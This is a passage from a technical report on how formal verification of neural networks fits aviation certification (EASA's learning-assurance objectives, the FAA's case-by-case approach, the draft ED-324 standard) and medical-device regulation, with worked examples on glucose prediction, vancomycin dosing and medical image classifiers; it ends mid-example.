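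DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, assumes that people write requirements and then write code to meet them. A reviewer can trace each piece of code to a requirement, and code that traces to none may do something nobody intended. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that this tracing doesn't work for a trained network, because its behaviour comes from examples and nobody can link a particular weight to a particular requirement. Even in the small network from earlier sections, the bound y ≤ 2 depends on all the weights together.

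Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. In conventional software, low coverage reveals code that the tests never reached. But every input to a neural network exercises all its neurons to some degree, so, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

Suppose a C version of the small network applies the same ReLU routine to each neuron in a loop. The input (0, 0.5) gives z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = −0.5, so this one test runs every line and takes both branches of the ReLU. If someone multiplied all the first-layer weights by 100, the same test would still give full coverage, but y could reach 200.

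DO-178C still applies to the code that runs the network. The gap is in the evidence that the weights are right.

### EASA's learning-assurance objectives

EASA asks for learning assurance, planned work to show that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". It set out the objectives for this work in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. For many objectives, the paper also describes an anticipated means of compliance, a way of meeting the objective that EASA expects to accept. The paper is not binding, but EASA can apply its contents to a particular project while formal rules are pending.

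An applicant first defines the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions under which the network is meant to work, and collects data that covers it. The applicant then trains the network and verifies it on separate test data. Finally, the applicant converts the network into the form that will run on the aircraft, which EASA calls the inference model, and verifies it again.

EASA distinguishes generalisation, stability and robustness. Generalisation is good performance on data the network has not seen. Stability means that ordinary disturbances, such as sensor noise, do not change the output much. Robustness concerns adverse conditions, including fog, inputs from outside the operational design domain, and inputs chosen to fool the network. In EASA's terms, a local robustness proof that covers sensor noise would therefore be evidence of stability.

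| Objective | What the applicant must do | Evidence EASA anticipates | Formal methods mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | Give numerical bounds on generalisation | Statistical theory, or bounds from a large test set | No |
| LM-11 | Analyse the stability of the learning algorithm | Control of the effects of changed training data or random starting weights | No |
| LM-12 | Verify the trained model's stability across the whole domain | Verification cases, including edge cases | No |
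| LM-13 | Verify the trained model's robustness | Test cases for adverse, out-of-domain and adversarial inputs | Yes, as "promising" |
| LM-14 | Check the generalisation bounds on test data | Recorded evidence that the bounds are valid | No |
| IMP-06 | Verify that conversion has not harmed the model's properties | Specific verification methods | Yes, as an example |
| IMP-09, IMP-10 | Verify the inference model's stability and robustness | Verification and test cases | No |

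Under LM-13, EASA adds that formal methods appear "limited to local evaluations" in the current state of research. The use it describes is also modest, because it relies on a mixed-integer solver's counterexamples and not on its proofs. The solver searches for inputs that fool the network, and the applicant adds them to the training data and retrains.

EASA's remark about local evaluations is fair for image networks but too pessimistic for networks with few inputs. Vidot's analysis of the Airbus braking-distance network covered the whole input space, and Julian's collision-avoidance proofs covered entire encounters. Proofs that broad would suit LM-12, which requires stability across the whole domain. An applicant could presumably propose them for LM-12 too, since EASA presents its means of compliance as ones applicants could use.

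EASA's strongest wording is under IMP-06, where it expects "specific verification methods" to be necessary to show that the inference model has kept the trained model's properties, and gives formal methods as the example. This is the rounding and code generation problem described earlier, which current tools handle poorly. EASA also mentions the simpler check of running both versions on the same test data and comparing the results. Applicants who use graphics processors face a further obstacle, because EASA says such hardware needs new guidance.

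EASA's coverage requirement is much weaker than a proof. When the applicant evaluates the trained model's performance, the tests must cover all pairs of operating parameters. With ten parameters, each divided into five ranges, there are 1,125 pairs of ranges to cover but almost 9.8 million full combinations. The tests could miss a failure that occurs only when three unusual conditions are present at once.

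### Bounds on generalisation

LM-04 asks for a limit on how much worse the network might perform in service than in development. Statistical learning theory provides limits of this kind. EASA gives one that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

gap < √[(d · log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n].

Here n is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated a pattern the chosen type of network can fit. If d is 10,000, n is one million and δ is 1%, the bound is about 0.23, so a network that erred on 1% of its training examples might err on 24% of inputs in service. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 1.2 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data.

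A large separate test set gives a better bound, because the calculation no longer depends on the network's complexity. By Hoeffding's inequality, a million independent test cases give 99% confidence that the error rate in service is at most 0.15 percentage points above the rate in the tests. This assumes that the test cases follow the same distribution as inputs in service. The bound also applies only to the average error rate, so it does not identify the inputs on which the network fails.

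Collins Aerospace, which makes avionics, has been looking for a bound that does not depend on probability. Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* presents a method from the company that replaces the statistical confidence level with a mathematical guarantee.

The small network illustrates one way to get such a guarantee. Its output changes by at most 2 for each unit of distance between inputs. Suppose the correct answer obeys the same limit, every point in the square is within 0.01 of a test point, and the error at every test point is at most 0.05. The network's output and the correct answer can each change by at most 0.02 between any point and its nearest test point, so the error anywhere in the square is at most 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.09. A square grid of about 20,000 tests covers the square this closely. With eight inputs, a similar grid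 would need about 4 × 10¹⁹ tests. The engineer also has to know how quickly the correct answer can change, which is realistic for a braking-distance model but not for a camera image.

### ForMuLA and MLEAP

ForMuLA, a joint EASA and Collins project on formal methods, published its report in April 2023. Its test case was a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance staff on the ground. According to EASA's summary, formal methods can assess a model's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour, and so serve several key certification objectives. In announcing the report, EASA singled out the objectives on the stability of the learning algorithm and the trained model, which correspond to LM-11 and LM-12.

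Proofs suit LM-12 much better than LM-11, because LM-12 concerns a single trained network, which is what a verifier analyses. LM-11 concerns how the result of training would change if the data or the random starting weights were different, so it covers many possible networks. The project combined formal methods with statistical techniques.

According to Cofer, ForMuLA proposed formal methods as an anticipated means of compliance for key objectives. EASA's concept paper, published a year later, adopted only part of this proposal and does not mention formal methods under either stability objective. EASA may have been cautious because, as it reported, the tools needed further development before they could handle machine-learning applications in general, especially models with many inputs. The report also discussed opportunities in principle and did not recommend particular methods or tools.

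A larger project, MLEAP, was a two-year search for concrete ways to meet the learning-assurance objectives. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out with EU research funding. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the notice announcing the final report, lists the report's subjects as representative data, guarantees of generalisation, and robustness. EASA chose three test cases: speech recognition for air traffic control, visual inspection for maintenance, and the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system.

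MLEAP identified and assessed some useful methods but did not produce an agreed list of acceptable ones. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, still finds no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods developers should use to meet EASA's objectives. An applicant who wants credit for a proof therefore has to negotiate that credit with EASA.

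### From guidance to regulation

EASA has begun to turn the concept paper into rules. It published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). An NPA is a draft open to public comment. This one contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, along with means of compliance and guidance. EASA wrote it in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems.

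The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reports that it applies to supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA calls these Level 1 and Level 2 AI. These levels describe how humans and machines share the work, and are separate from assurance levels A to E.

None of this is in force yet. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of 10 September EASA had not published its responses, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). EASA had planned to issue a second proposal in 2026 that would write the general framework into the rules for individual areas of aviation, but Ryan described it as still to come.

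In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The new issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge (EASA, 2026). It also covers Level 3 systems, which may operate with no human present.

### The joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983

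For conventional software, both authorities accept DO-178C, so an applicant can prepare one body of evidence for Europe and the United States. A joint committee of two standards organisations, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, has been working on an equivalent for machine learning since 2019. EUROCAE calls the document ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983.

The committee described its seventh draft to the FAA in August 2025. According to the slides from that meeting, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition covers only supervised learning done before deployment, so the network cannot change in service. Applicants must still carry out a conventional hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if that assessment requires anything stricter than level C.

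The standard is not out yet. In August 2025, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The companion document of worked use cases has slipped further, from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027.

The text of the committee's slides does not mention formal verification. It describes a performance-based approach, in which safety depends on reaching set thresholds and accepting some error. How much a proof can contribute depends on how the applicant writes the requirement. For example, the applicant needs statistics to show that a detector misses at most 1% of obstacles. Tests cannot establish that a controller will never turn towards a nearby aircraft, but a proof might.

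Bezzecchi and colleagues report that both authorities had reservations about the standard. EASA worried mainly that it would arrive too late to support the new European rules, and the delay has made that worry more serious. EASA also wanted the standard to cover air traffic management as well as aircraft, and to reflect a wide range of industry experience.

The FAA's objection was more fundamental. It thought that the standard put too much emphasis on the development process and too little on evaluating the deployed network. A team can follow every step of a good process and still produce a bad network. The FAA wants applicants to write requirements for six characteristics of the trained model and show that the deployed system meets them:

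- precision, or how closely the outputs match the expected outputs in the data;
- behaviour, both inside and outside the operational design domain;
- expected error in use;
- the level of confidence in the output;
- sensitivity to changes in the input;
- completeness of the data across the valid inputs.

Proofs fit this approach well in one respect, because they are evidence about the network itself rather than how a team built it. Robustness proofs directly address sensitivity, and proofs of safety rules address behaviour. But the FAA defines expected error and level of confidence statistically, so an applicant would still need test data for them even if a verifier proved every safety rule.

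### The FAA's case-by-case route

The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. In its 2024 roadmap, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, the FAA plans to use existing certification methods wherever they work and to begin with low-criticality functions. It also separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service, and will approve learned systems first. This restriction also makes formal verification more practical, because a proof about a network that keeps changing would soon be out of date.

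When an applicant raises a question that the existing rules do not settle, the FAA can record an agreed answer in an issue paper. Collins used this process for Recommended Cruise Level, a function that suggests the best altitude to the pilot. A compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. The function is at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. Collins and the FAA chose it as a low-risk trial.

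Bezzecchi and colleagues list what Collins submitted at the start:

- a description of the network, its intended use and its operational design domain;
- an account of the training data and the training process;
- test results showing that the trained model met its requirements for accuracy and reliability.

The FAA and Collins then agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA documented in an approved issue paper. It applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular kinds of equipment. The network had to meet the normal assurance requirements in full, even though it was only a small part of a larger system.

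The published list of evidence does not include formal proofs. Cofer, who co-wrote that account, works for Collins and has presented its research on formal verification, so he would probably have mentioned proofs if they had been important to the agreement. The issue paper may contain more detail. At level D, test results may have been enough.

### Could proofs justify levels A and B?

EASA will initially accept only applications whose machine-learning parts contain no level A or B items. For unsupervised learning, where the training data has no labels, EASA sets the limit at level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute the exclusion of levels A and B to limited experience with machine learning in service and a lack of accepted assurance techniques. They expect EASA to revisit the exclusion as techniques improve. The committee writing the joint standard, whose members include both authorities,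 had not agreed on guidance for levels A and B either.

One argument for using proofs at levels A and B is that it takes an enormous number of tests to show that catastrophic failures are rare enough, while a proof can cover every input in the domain at once. Regulators already give credit for sound formal analysis of conventional software under DO-333. A valid proof about the installed code seems to deserve as much credit when a network has a few physical inputs and clear safety rules.

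As earlier sections described, the main obstacles to turning existing results into such a proof are rounding on the installed hardware, the need to qualify or check the verifier, and written rules that may be incomplete, especially for camera images.

ForMuLA and Clavière's work support only the narrower claim that formal methods can help meet particular objectives. That claim is well founded for small networks, but no proof can make up for the lack of service experience. Proofs are therefore likely to be necessary for some level A and B functions, but not sufficient for any of them.

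An applicant could use the FAA's incremental approach to find out how useful proofs are. It could submit them alongside test results for a small level C or D network, where a mistake in the method would do less harm, and compare the failures that each reveals.

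## What has been proved about networks for medical devices?

Researchers have proved that some small prototype networks that predict blood glucose or choose a drug dose satisfy safety rules. They have also proved local robustness for classifiers of very small medical images. None of these networks comes from a marketed device, although a manufacturer could have verified a network in a marketed device without publishing the result.

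### More insulin should never raise predicted glucose

An artificial pancreas connects a glucose sensor to an insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies cannot make insulin. Its control program predicts the patient's glucose and sets the dose accordingly. In *Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks*, Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan train networks to predict glucose and use mixed-integer optimisation to choose the dose. If such a network wrongly predicts that insulin raises glucose, the program may give more insulin to a patient whose glucose is already dangerously low.

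A network can learn this mistake from accurate data. Patients often take a large dose just before a meal, and the meal then raises their glucose. Meal records are unreliable, so designers often leave them out of the inputs. The training data then contains large doses followed by rises in glucose, without the meals that caused them.

Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020), in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, looked for this mistake in three networks trained on data from a clinical trial. Each takes seven glucose readings and seven insulin doses from the past half hour and predicts glucose an hour ahead. The basic network has two hidden layers of eight ReLUs. The second keeps glucose and insulin separate in its first layer. The third does the same and also restricts the signs of its weights so that insulin can only lower the prediction.

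The specification compares two runs with the same glucose readings G. The insulin doses I and I′ are also the same, except that one dose in I′ is larger by at most 0.1 units:

f(G, I′) ≤ f(G, I).

Kushner and colleagues put two copies of the network into one mixed-integer problem, as Vidot later did for brake states, and computed the largest possible value of f(G, I′) − f(G, I). If that value is zero or less, the rule holds. Glucose could take any value from 40 to 400 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), changing by at most 25 mg/dL between readings, and the dose being tested could be up to 5 units. The proof also covers larger increases, because each is a series of small ones.

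| Forecast | Root-mean-square error | Within 20% of the true value | Does the rule hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic network | 46 mg/dL | 63% | No |
| Separate first layer | 47 mg/dL | 62% | No |
| Separate first layer, restricted signs | 46 mg/dL | 61% | Yes, proved |
| Glucose will stay as it is now | 56 mg/dL | 58% | Yes, trivially |

An extra 0.1 units of insulin could raise the predicted glucose by about 25 mg/dL. The first counterexample used glucose readings that doctors would rarely see, so Kushner and colleagues repeated the check on 10,800 glucose sequences from the trial and let the solver vary only the insulin. In the worst cases, extra insulin still raised the prediction by almost as much. In one, the patient's glucose had fallen to 43 mg/dL, and raising an earlier dose from 0.21 to 0.31 units raised the prediction from 181 to 208 mg/dL.

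This analysis was exact, and its counterexamples made the danger clear. Static analysis alone would have left the two faulty networks undecided. It would be more useful on a larger predictor, where it could show, before the solver starts, that many ReLUs are stable. The third network doesn't need a solver, because the signs of its weights are enough to prove the rule.

Restricting signs also limits what a network can learn. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) offers an alternative for any ReLU network. The designer adds a training penalty for breaking the rule, checks the trained network with an optimisation solver, and repeats with a larger penalty until the network passes.

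The forecast in the last row of the table, that glucose will not change, never breaks the rule even though it ignores insulin completely. A predictor therefore needs evidence of accuracy as well. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) combines the two kinds of evidence for a glucose predictor trained on 30 simulated patients, using tests for the main requirement and formal verification for eight narrower ones. The predictor's two hidden layers have only eight neurons each, partly because larger networks are harder to verify.

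### A drug limit that holds after every dose

Vancomycin is an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations and fail to cure the infection at low ones. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) verified a network that chooses a dose every 12 hours from the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLUs. They aimed to prove that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the patient receives.

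A network verifier cannot prove this directly, because the concentration follows exponential curves and the number of doses has no limit. Sirman and colleagues therefore reduced the problem to a rule about one dose. In their model, a dose D raises the concentration by at most k·D, where k depends on how the patient absorbs and clears the drug. If c is the current concentration and f(c) the recommended dose, the rule is

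c + k·f(c) ≤ C_safe.

Suppose the limit is 20, the current concentration is 15, and each 100 mg adds at most 1. The network may then recommend no more than 500 mg. Doses are spaced far enough apart for each one's effect to peak before the next decision, so the contributions of all earlier doses are falling by then. The concentration is therefore still within the limit, and applying the same rule to the next dose keeps it there.

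Marabou checked the one-dose rule, and the proof assistant Rocq checked the argument that extends it to any number of doses. The one-dose rule leaves almost no margin when the concentration is near the limit, so an exact method suits it. Static analysis might have checked the lower concentrations faster. But if it had followed the whole treatment step by step, its errors could have grown with each dose, and it could have covered only a fixed number of doses.

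The proof covers only patients who weigh 50 to 100 kg, and each Marabou check uses only one set of values for the constants that determine k. Rocq accepts Marabou's answer without checking a certificate. The formula for total concentration leaves out any drug already in the blood at the start, although the same argument should work with it included.

The clinical evidence is even weaker. The model assumes that patients swallow vancomycin, but doctors give it through a vein for severe infections because the gut absorbs little of it. The training data was synthetic, and Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well the network treats patients, since they built it to demonstrate the method. The rule also sets no minimum dose, so a network that always recommended almost no vancomycin would satisfy it.

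Developers can also use proofs to choose between networks. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation* (2023), researchers trained control policies to steer a colonoscope through a simulated colon, formally checked each for safety violations, and selected those that satisfied every constraint.

Choosing among several trained networks can help because training is partly random. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten digit classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. The classifiers were almost equally accurate, but the share of images with a robustness proof averaged 54%, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. A manufacturer that retrains a network therefore has to verify it again. Le and Cao also warn against choosing the network with the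 most proofs on a sample of images, because its advantage may not carry over to other images. A proof that covers a whole range of inputs avoids this problem within that range.

### Small chest and skin images

MedMNIST is a collection of medical images reduced to 28 by 28 pixels, small enough for verification to be practical. DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam used it in *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations* to check classifiers that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays or sort skin lesions into seven classes. For each task, they trained one network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons and one small convolutional network.

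They checked two kinds of local robustness. One lets every pixel change independently by 1 to 5 of the 256 brightness levels. The other adds the same amount, up to 5 or 10 levels, to every pixel, as a rough model of differences in exposure. Each verifier received the same 320 questions:

| Verifier | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | 200 | 49 | 71 |
| α,β-CROWN | 206 | 111 | 3 |

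Marabou, an exact solver, had two minutes per question and left 71 undecided. α,β-CROWN, which combines static bounds with branch and bound, settled 68 of those. It found counterexamples for 62 of them, so using both tools mostly revealed more failures rather than more proofs. The two tools never disagreed on a question that both settled. The totals in the paper's text differ slightly from these counts, but not enough to change the comparison.

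DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam conclude that brightness shifts expose worse failures than independent pixel changes. For the convolutional pneumonia classifier, the verifiers reported 23 counterexamples with brightness shifts and one with pixel changes. But most of the brightness shifts were larger than the pixel changes. At equal size, independent pixel changes include every brightness shift, so a diagnosis proved stable under pixel changes is also stable under brightness shifts. The results show that a change of 2% to 4% of the brightness scale can alter these networks' diagnoses.

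Modelling a scanner's effects pixel by pixel can also make a proof unnecessarily hard. VeriVITAL's *Medical Imaging*, a guide to the reachability tool NNV, covers gamma correction, which changes a pixel's brightness p to p^γ. As usual with NNV, the guide suggests exact analysis only if approximate analysis is inconclusive. Its example gives each pixel its own range. If γ is between 0.8 and 1.25, a pixel at 0.5 can end up anywhere from 0.42 to 0.57. Real gamma correction gives all pixels at 0.5 the same new value, but the analysis also allows one to become 0.42 and another 0.57. A proof still covers every real correction, but the check may fail because of images that no scanner would produce.

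### Full-size scans

Many medical networks do segmentation, labelling every point in a scan, for example to outline a lesion. Johnson (2024) describes what he calls the first formal verification of medical image segmentation, which covered multiple sclerosis lesions in three-dimensional MRI scans. In *Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation*, Stuart (2025) presents a static analysis for U-Nets, a common type of segmentation network, and uses graphics processors to handle the large scans. This kind of analysis can put an upper limit on how much of the outline could change, but it doesn't produce an example of a scan that causes such a change.

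Exact methods can give a definite answer about a network, but probably not when it is as large as those that segment lung X-rays. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) write in *NNV3* that high-dimensional segmentation "defeats exact verification". For the lung X-ray networks, they instead use NNV's sampling-based method, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

### A proof of robustness can protect a wrong diagnosis

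Local robustness does not depend on the patient's true condition, so a network that labels every image healthy is perfectly robust. If a network classifies a pneumonia patient's X-ray as healthy, a robustness proof guarantees that it will classify all nearby images as healthy too.

DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam avoided this problem by verifying only images that their networks had classified correctly, but in a clinic nobody knows the correct label in advance. Their networks misclassified about 17% of the chest images and 30% of the skin images, so even if robustness were proved for every chest image, about one in six would still be misclassified.

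*Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) states a more useful goal, which is to correctly classify every real image of each category and every small alteration of those images. This requires a definition of "every real image", for which the paper proposes a learned image generator. As with generated camera images, the proof would then leave out any images the generator never produces, such as those showing a rare form of pneumonia.

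### Differences between scanners, hospitals and patients

A distance bound describes most clinical variation poorly. If a patient moves slightly between two X-rays, some pixels can change by more than any practical bound allows, as they can when an aircraft's camera tilts, but the diagnosis should stay the same. An early tumour should change the diagnosis, yet it may alter only a few pixels slightly and stay within the bound. Moving a network to another hospital can also change the scanner, the patients' ages and the severity of their disease all at once.

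Researchers do not always use clinical measurements to set how much an input may change. *VNN* (2023), which aims to make networks easier to verify, includes networks for heart-rhythm and seizure recordings. The largest changes it allowed were 0.2 for heart signals and 0.01 for seizure signals, and the researchers chose these ranges according to how robust the networks were. A clinical claim would need a range based on how much real recordings vary.

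*FANNet* (2019), an older study, gives a result that is easier to interpret. It used model checking, an exhaustive search, on a leukaemia classifier and found that the classifier tolerated input noise of up to 11%. A laboratory could compare that figure with its own measurement error. Static analysis might have extended the check to a larger network, but with a looser estimate of the tolerance. The search also confirmed a bias in the training data, which a tolerance figure alone would not show.

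*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) argues that worst-case robustness is less useful in practice than the probability of failure under realistic image corruption, and tests this approach on MedMNIST. This probability is likely the better guide to everyday performance if the simulated corruption resembles that in hospital images, but it cannot show that a particular failure is impossible.

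A proof can rule out a failure completely, which matters when the failure is hard to notice. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019) describes changes to heart recordings that were invisible to people but made a network report the wrong rhythm. Such changes were not rare, and the paper suggests certifying networks by mathematical proof. For a recording that a cardiologist has labelled, a robustness proof could show that no change up to a stated size would make the network report the wrong rhythm.

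The glucose study makes an even stronger case for verification, because accuracy figures alone would not have exposed the two faulty networks.

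## What evidence do medical-device regulators accept?

Medical-device regulators rely mainly on risk management, records of how the manufacturer built the software, and the device's performance on patient data. They don't ask for mathematical proofs about neural networks, but their rules allow manufacturers to submit them.

### Software evidence in a US submission

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes, from I (low risk) to III (high risk). According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA has authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI, most of them through the 510(k) route for moderate-risk devices. This route requires a manufacturer to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, so the manufacturer has little reason to prove anything that the maker of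 the older device never proved. A class III device needs premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

The FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) sets out what software documentation a manufacturer should submit. The higher of its two levels, Enhanced, applies if a software flaw could create a probable risk of death or serious injury, before counting any safeguards. A program that sets insulin doses would presumably need Enhanced documentation, which adds the detailed software design and the unit and integration test reports.

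A verifier could contribute to several of the documents:

| Document | What it contains | Possible use of a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements specification | What the software must do, with its ranges and limits | Supplies the properties to check |
| Risk management file | Hazards, the measures that control them, and evidence that the measures work | Proves that a control works for every input in a range |
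| Test reports | Expected results, actual results, and a pass or fail | Finds failing inputs worth adding to the tests |
| List of unresolved anomalies | Known defects and the reasons for leaving them | Supplies counterexamples that the manufacturer chose not to fix |

FDA guidance defines software verification as "confirmation by objective evidence" that the output of a development phase meets that phase's requirements. The methods it lists include testing, code inspections, design reviews and traceability analysis, but not formal proof or static analysis. Manufacturers may still use formal verification, because a valid proof fits the definition. The guidance is also not binding, so they may use other approaches that satisfy the law.

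The FDA asks for a trace from hazard to evidence, although its own example ends in test cases rather than a proof. For the glucose predictors described in the previous section, the hazard would be giving too much insulin to a patient whose glucose is already low. The requirement would be that more insulin never raises the predicted glucose, the design measure would be restricting the signs of the weights, and the evidence would be a proof that this measure works.

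The FDA warns that manufacturers often can't estimate the probability of a software failure, and suggests assuming a probability of 1 where a worst case is appropriate. Under that assumption, the severity of the harm and the quality of the safeguards matter most. A proof in this risk file can then show that a safeguard has no gaps, rather than support a figure such as one failure in a billion hours, as it would in an aviation safety assessment.

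Two international standards support this system. Under ISO 14971, the risk management standard, the manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates and controls the risks, judges the remaining risk, and keeps collecting information once the device is in use. IEC 62304 covers the software life cycle, from planning to maintenance. Class C is the strictest of its three safety classes, the reverse of aviation's lettering. IEC 62304 requires the manufacturer to choose and document its verification methods, which can include formal methods. A manufacturer can declare conformity to parts of IEC 62304 instead of submitting some of its development and maintenance records to the FDA.

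### Evidence about the model

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) adds recommendations for devices that use AI, but it is still a draft. The FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. In October 2026, the FDA made the final version a top priority for the next 12 months, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

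Under the draft, the manufacturer should submit test results on data the developers did not use to build the model, both overall and for subgroups of patients. It should set its acceptance criteria in advance and typically report 95% confidence intervals. Suppose the goal is to detect at least 90% of cancers. A network that finds 95 of 100 would miss this goal, because its interval starts at about 89%. One that finds 950 of 1,000 would meet it, because its interval starts at about 93%. Proving that either network is robust would not change its interval.

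For devices that help doctors read images, the main evidence is usually a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the device. No verifier can predict how a doctor will respond to a network's output.

Proofs are more relevant to robustness. Where the risk justifies it, the FDA wants manufacturers to assess robustness to reasonably foreseeable changes in the input and conditions of use. The draft's appendix on performance validation warns that image classifiers may be sensitive to shifts, rotations, changes in lighting and random noise, especially if the images come from an ordinary smartphone. The appendix recommends precision studies, in which operators measure the same patient repeatedly, but does not mention formal proof.

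A precision study could provide a clinical reason for the size of the allowed change, which most of the medical proofs lack. If repeated photographs of the same lesion differ in brightness by up to 3%, a verifier could check that brightness changes of up to 3% never alter the network's answer. The proof would cover only uniform brightness changes to the images checked.

The FDA does not want developers to adjust a model in response to its test results. If a manufacturer runs a verifier on its test images and retrains on the counterexamples, those images are no longer independent test data. The manufacturer should instead look for counterexamples around development images and save the test set for the final evaluation.

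The draft includes analytical studies among its possible sources of evidence. It also encourages manufacturers that plan to use novel validation methods to consult the agency early through the Q-Submission Program. A manufacturer that wants credit for a proof could use this program to agree with the agency on the property, the tool and the input range before it applies.

The FDA's latest ideas also focus mostly on testing. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes an August discussion paper that suggests benchmark tests followed by clinical confirmation. The discussion paper is not policy, and it concerns generative models, which are far larger than the networks exact methods can handle.

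### The infusion-pump precedent

The FDA has used software analysis and structured safety arguments for infusion pumps, which deliver fluids and drugs to patients at controlled rates. Between 2005 and 2009, it received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving these pumps, and manufacturers issued 87 recalls. The causes included software defects, confusing controls, and mechanical and electrical faults. One software defect, key bounce, made a pump register one key press as several, so a nurse who entered 10 millilitres per hour could set a rate of 100.

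In 2010 the FDA began an initiative to make pumps safer and offered to analyse manufacturers' code before they applied. FDA engineers already had experience with static analysis tools. *Static Analysis of Medical Device Software using CodeSonar* (2008), by Jetley, Jones and Anderson, describes using a commercial analyser that looks for likely programming errors. CodeSonar can miss errors, so it is not sound in the sense used here, and a clean result does not prove that the code is free of them.

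The FDA also worked with university researchers on a generic pump design and a set of safety requirements that anyone could use. In *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software*, Kim, Ayoub and colleagues (2011) modelled such a pump, verified the model against the requirements by model checking, and generated code from it. They still had to test the code's timing on the hardware, because the proof covered only the model.

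The FDA's final guidance, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), recommends that manufacturers submit a safety case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. It does not require formal proof before a pump can be sold.

This is a useful but limited precedent for proofs about neural networks. After a long record of failures, the FDA was willing to examine code and ask for a different kind of argument. But analysing a pump's code for programming errors would not reveal that a network had learned the wrong relationship between insulin and glucose, because the code could be free of such errors even if the weights were wrong.

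### Must an update's proofs be redone?

Manufacturers often want to retrain a model after it goes on sale, for example with data from new hospitals. The FDA normally requires a new submission for a significant change. Since 2022, US law has allowed the agency to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes and how the manufacturer will assess them. The manufacturer can then make changes consistent with the plan without another submission. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in August 2025.

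The FDA does not require proofs, so it does not automatically require a manufacturer to repeat one after retraining. But if the manufacturer's update plan makes a proof a condition for releasing an update, releasing the update without that proof departs from the plan. A proof applies to one set of weights, so to claim that the proven property still holds after retraining, the manufacturer needs either a new proof or an argument that the old one still applies.

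For conventional software, the FDA recommends a regression analysis, a documented review of what a change could affect, to decide which tests to repeat. This is difficult for a retrained network because every weight may have changed and any output may be different. However, an engineer can sometimes calculate a limit on how much the outputs have changed.

Take the small network from earlier sections, with the property y ≤ 2.5. Suppose retraining changes each of its four first-layer weights by at most 0.1. Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, so z₁ and z₂ each change by at most 0.2. A ReLU never enlarges a change, so y changes by at most 0.4. The exact method had proved that y ≤ 2 for the old network, so the new one satisfies

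y ≤ 2 + 0.4 = 2.4.

The engineer doesn't need to run the verifier again, provided the manufacturer kept the stronger result, y ≤ 2. If the manufacturer had recorded only that y ≤ 2.5 passed, the same calculation would give 2.9, which would be inconclusive.

A larger update might produce

z₁ = 1.2x₁ + 0.8x₂ and z₂ = 1.2x₁ − 0.8x₂.

Each weight has now changed by 0.2, so the calculation allows y to reach 2.8. The old proof is still useful, because it records which cases were enough to settle the question. The verifier can go straight to those three cases and bound them with the new weights:

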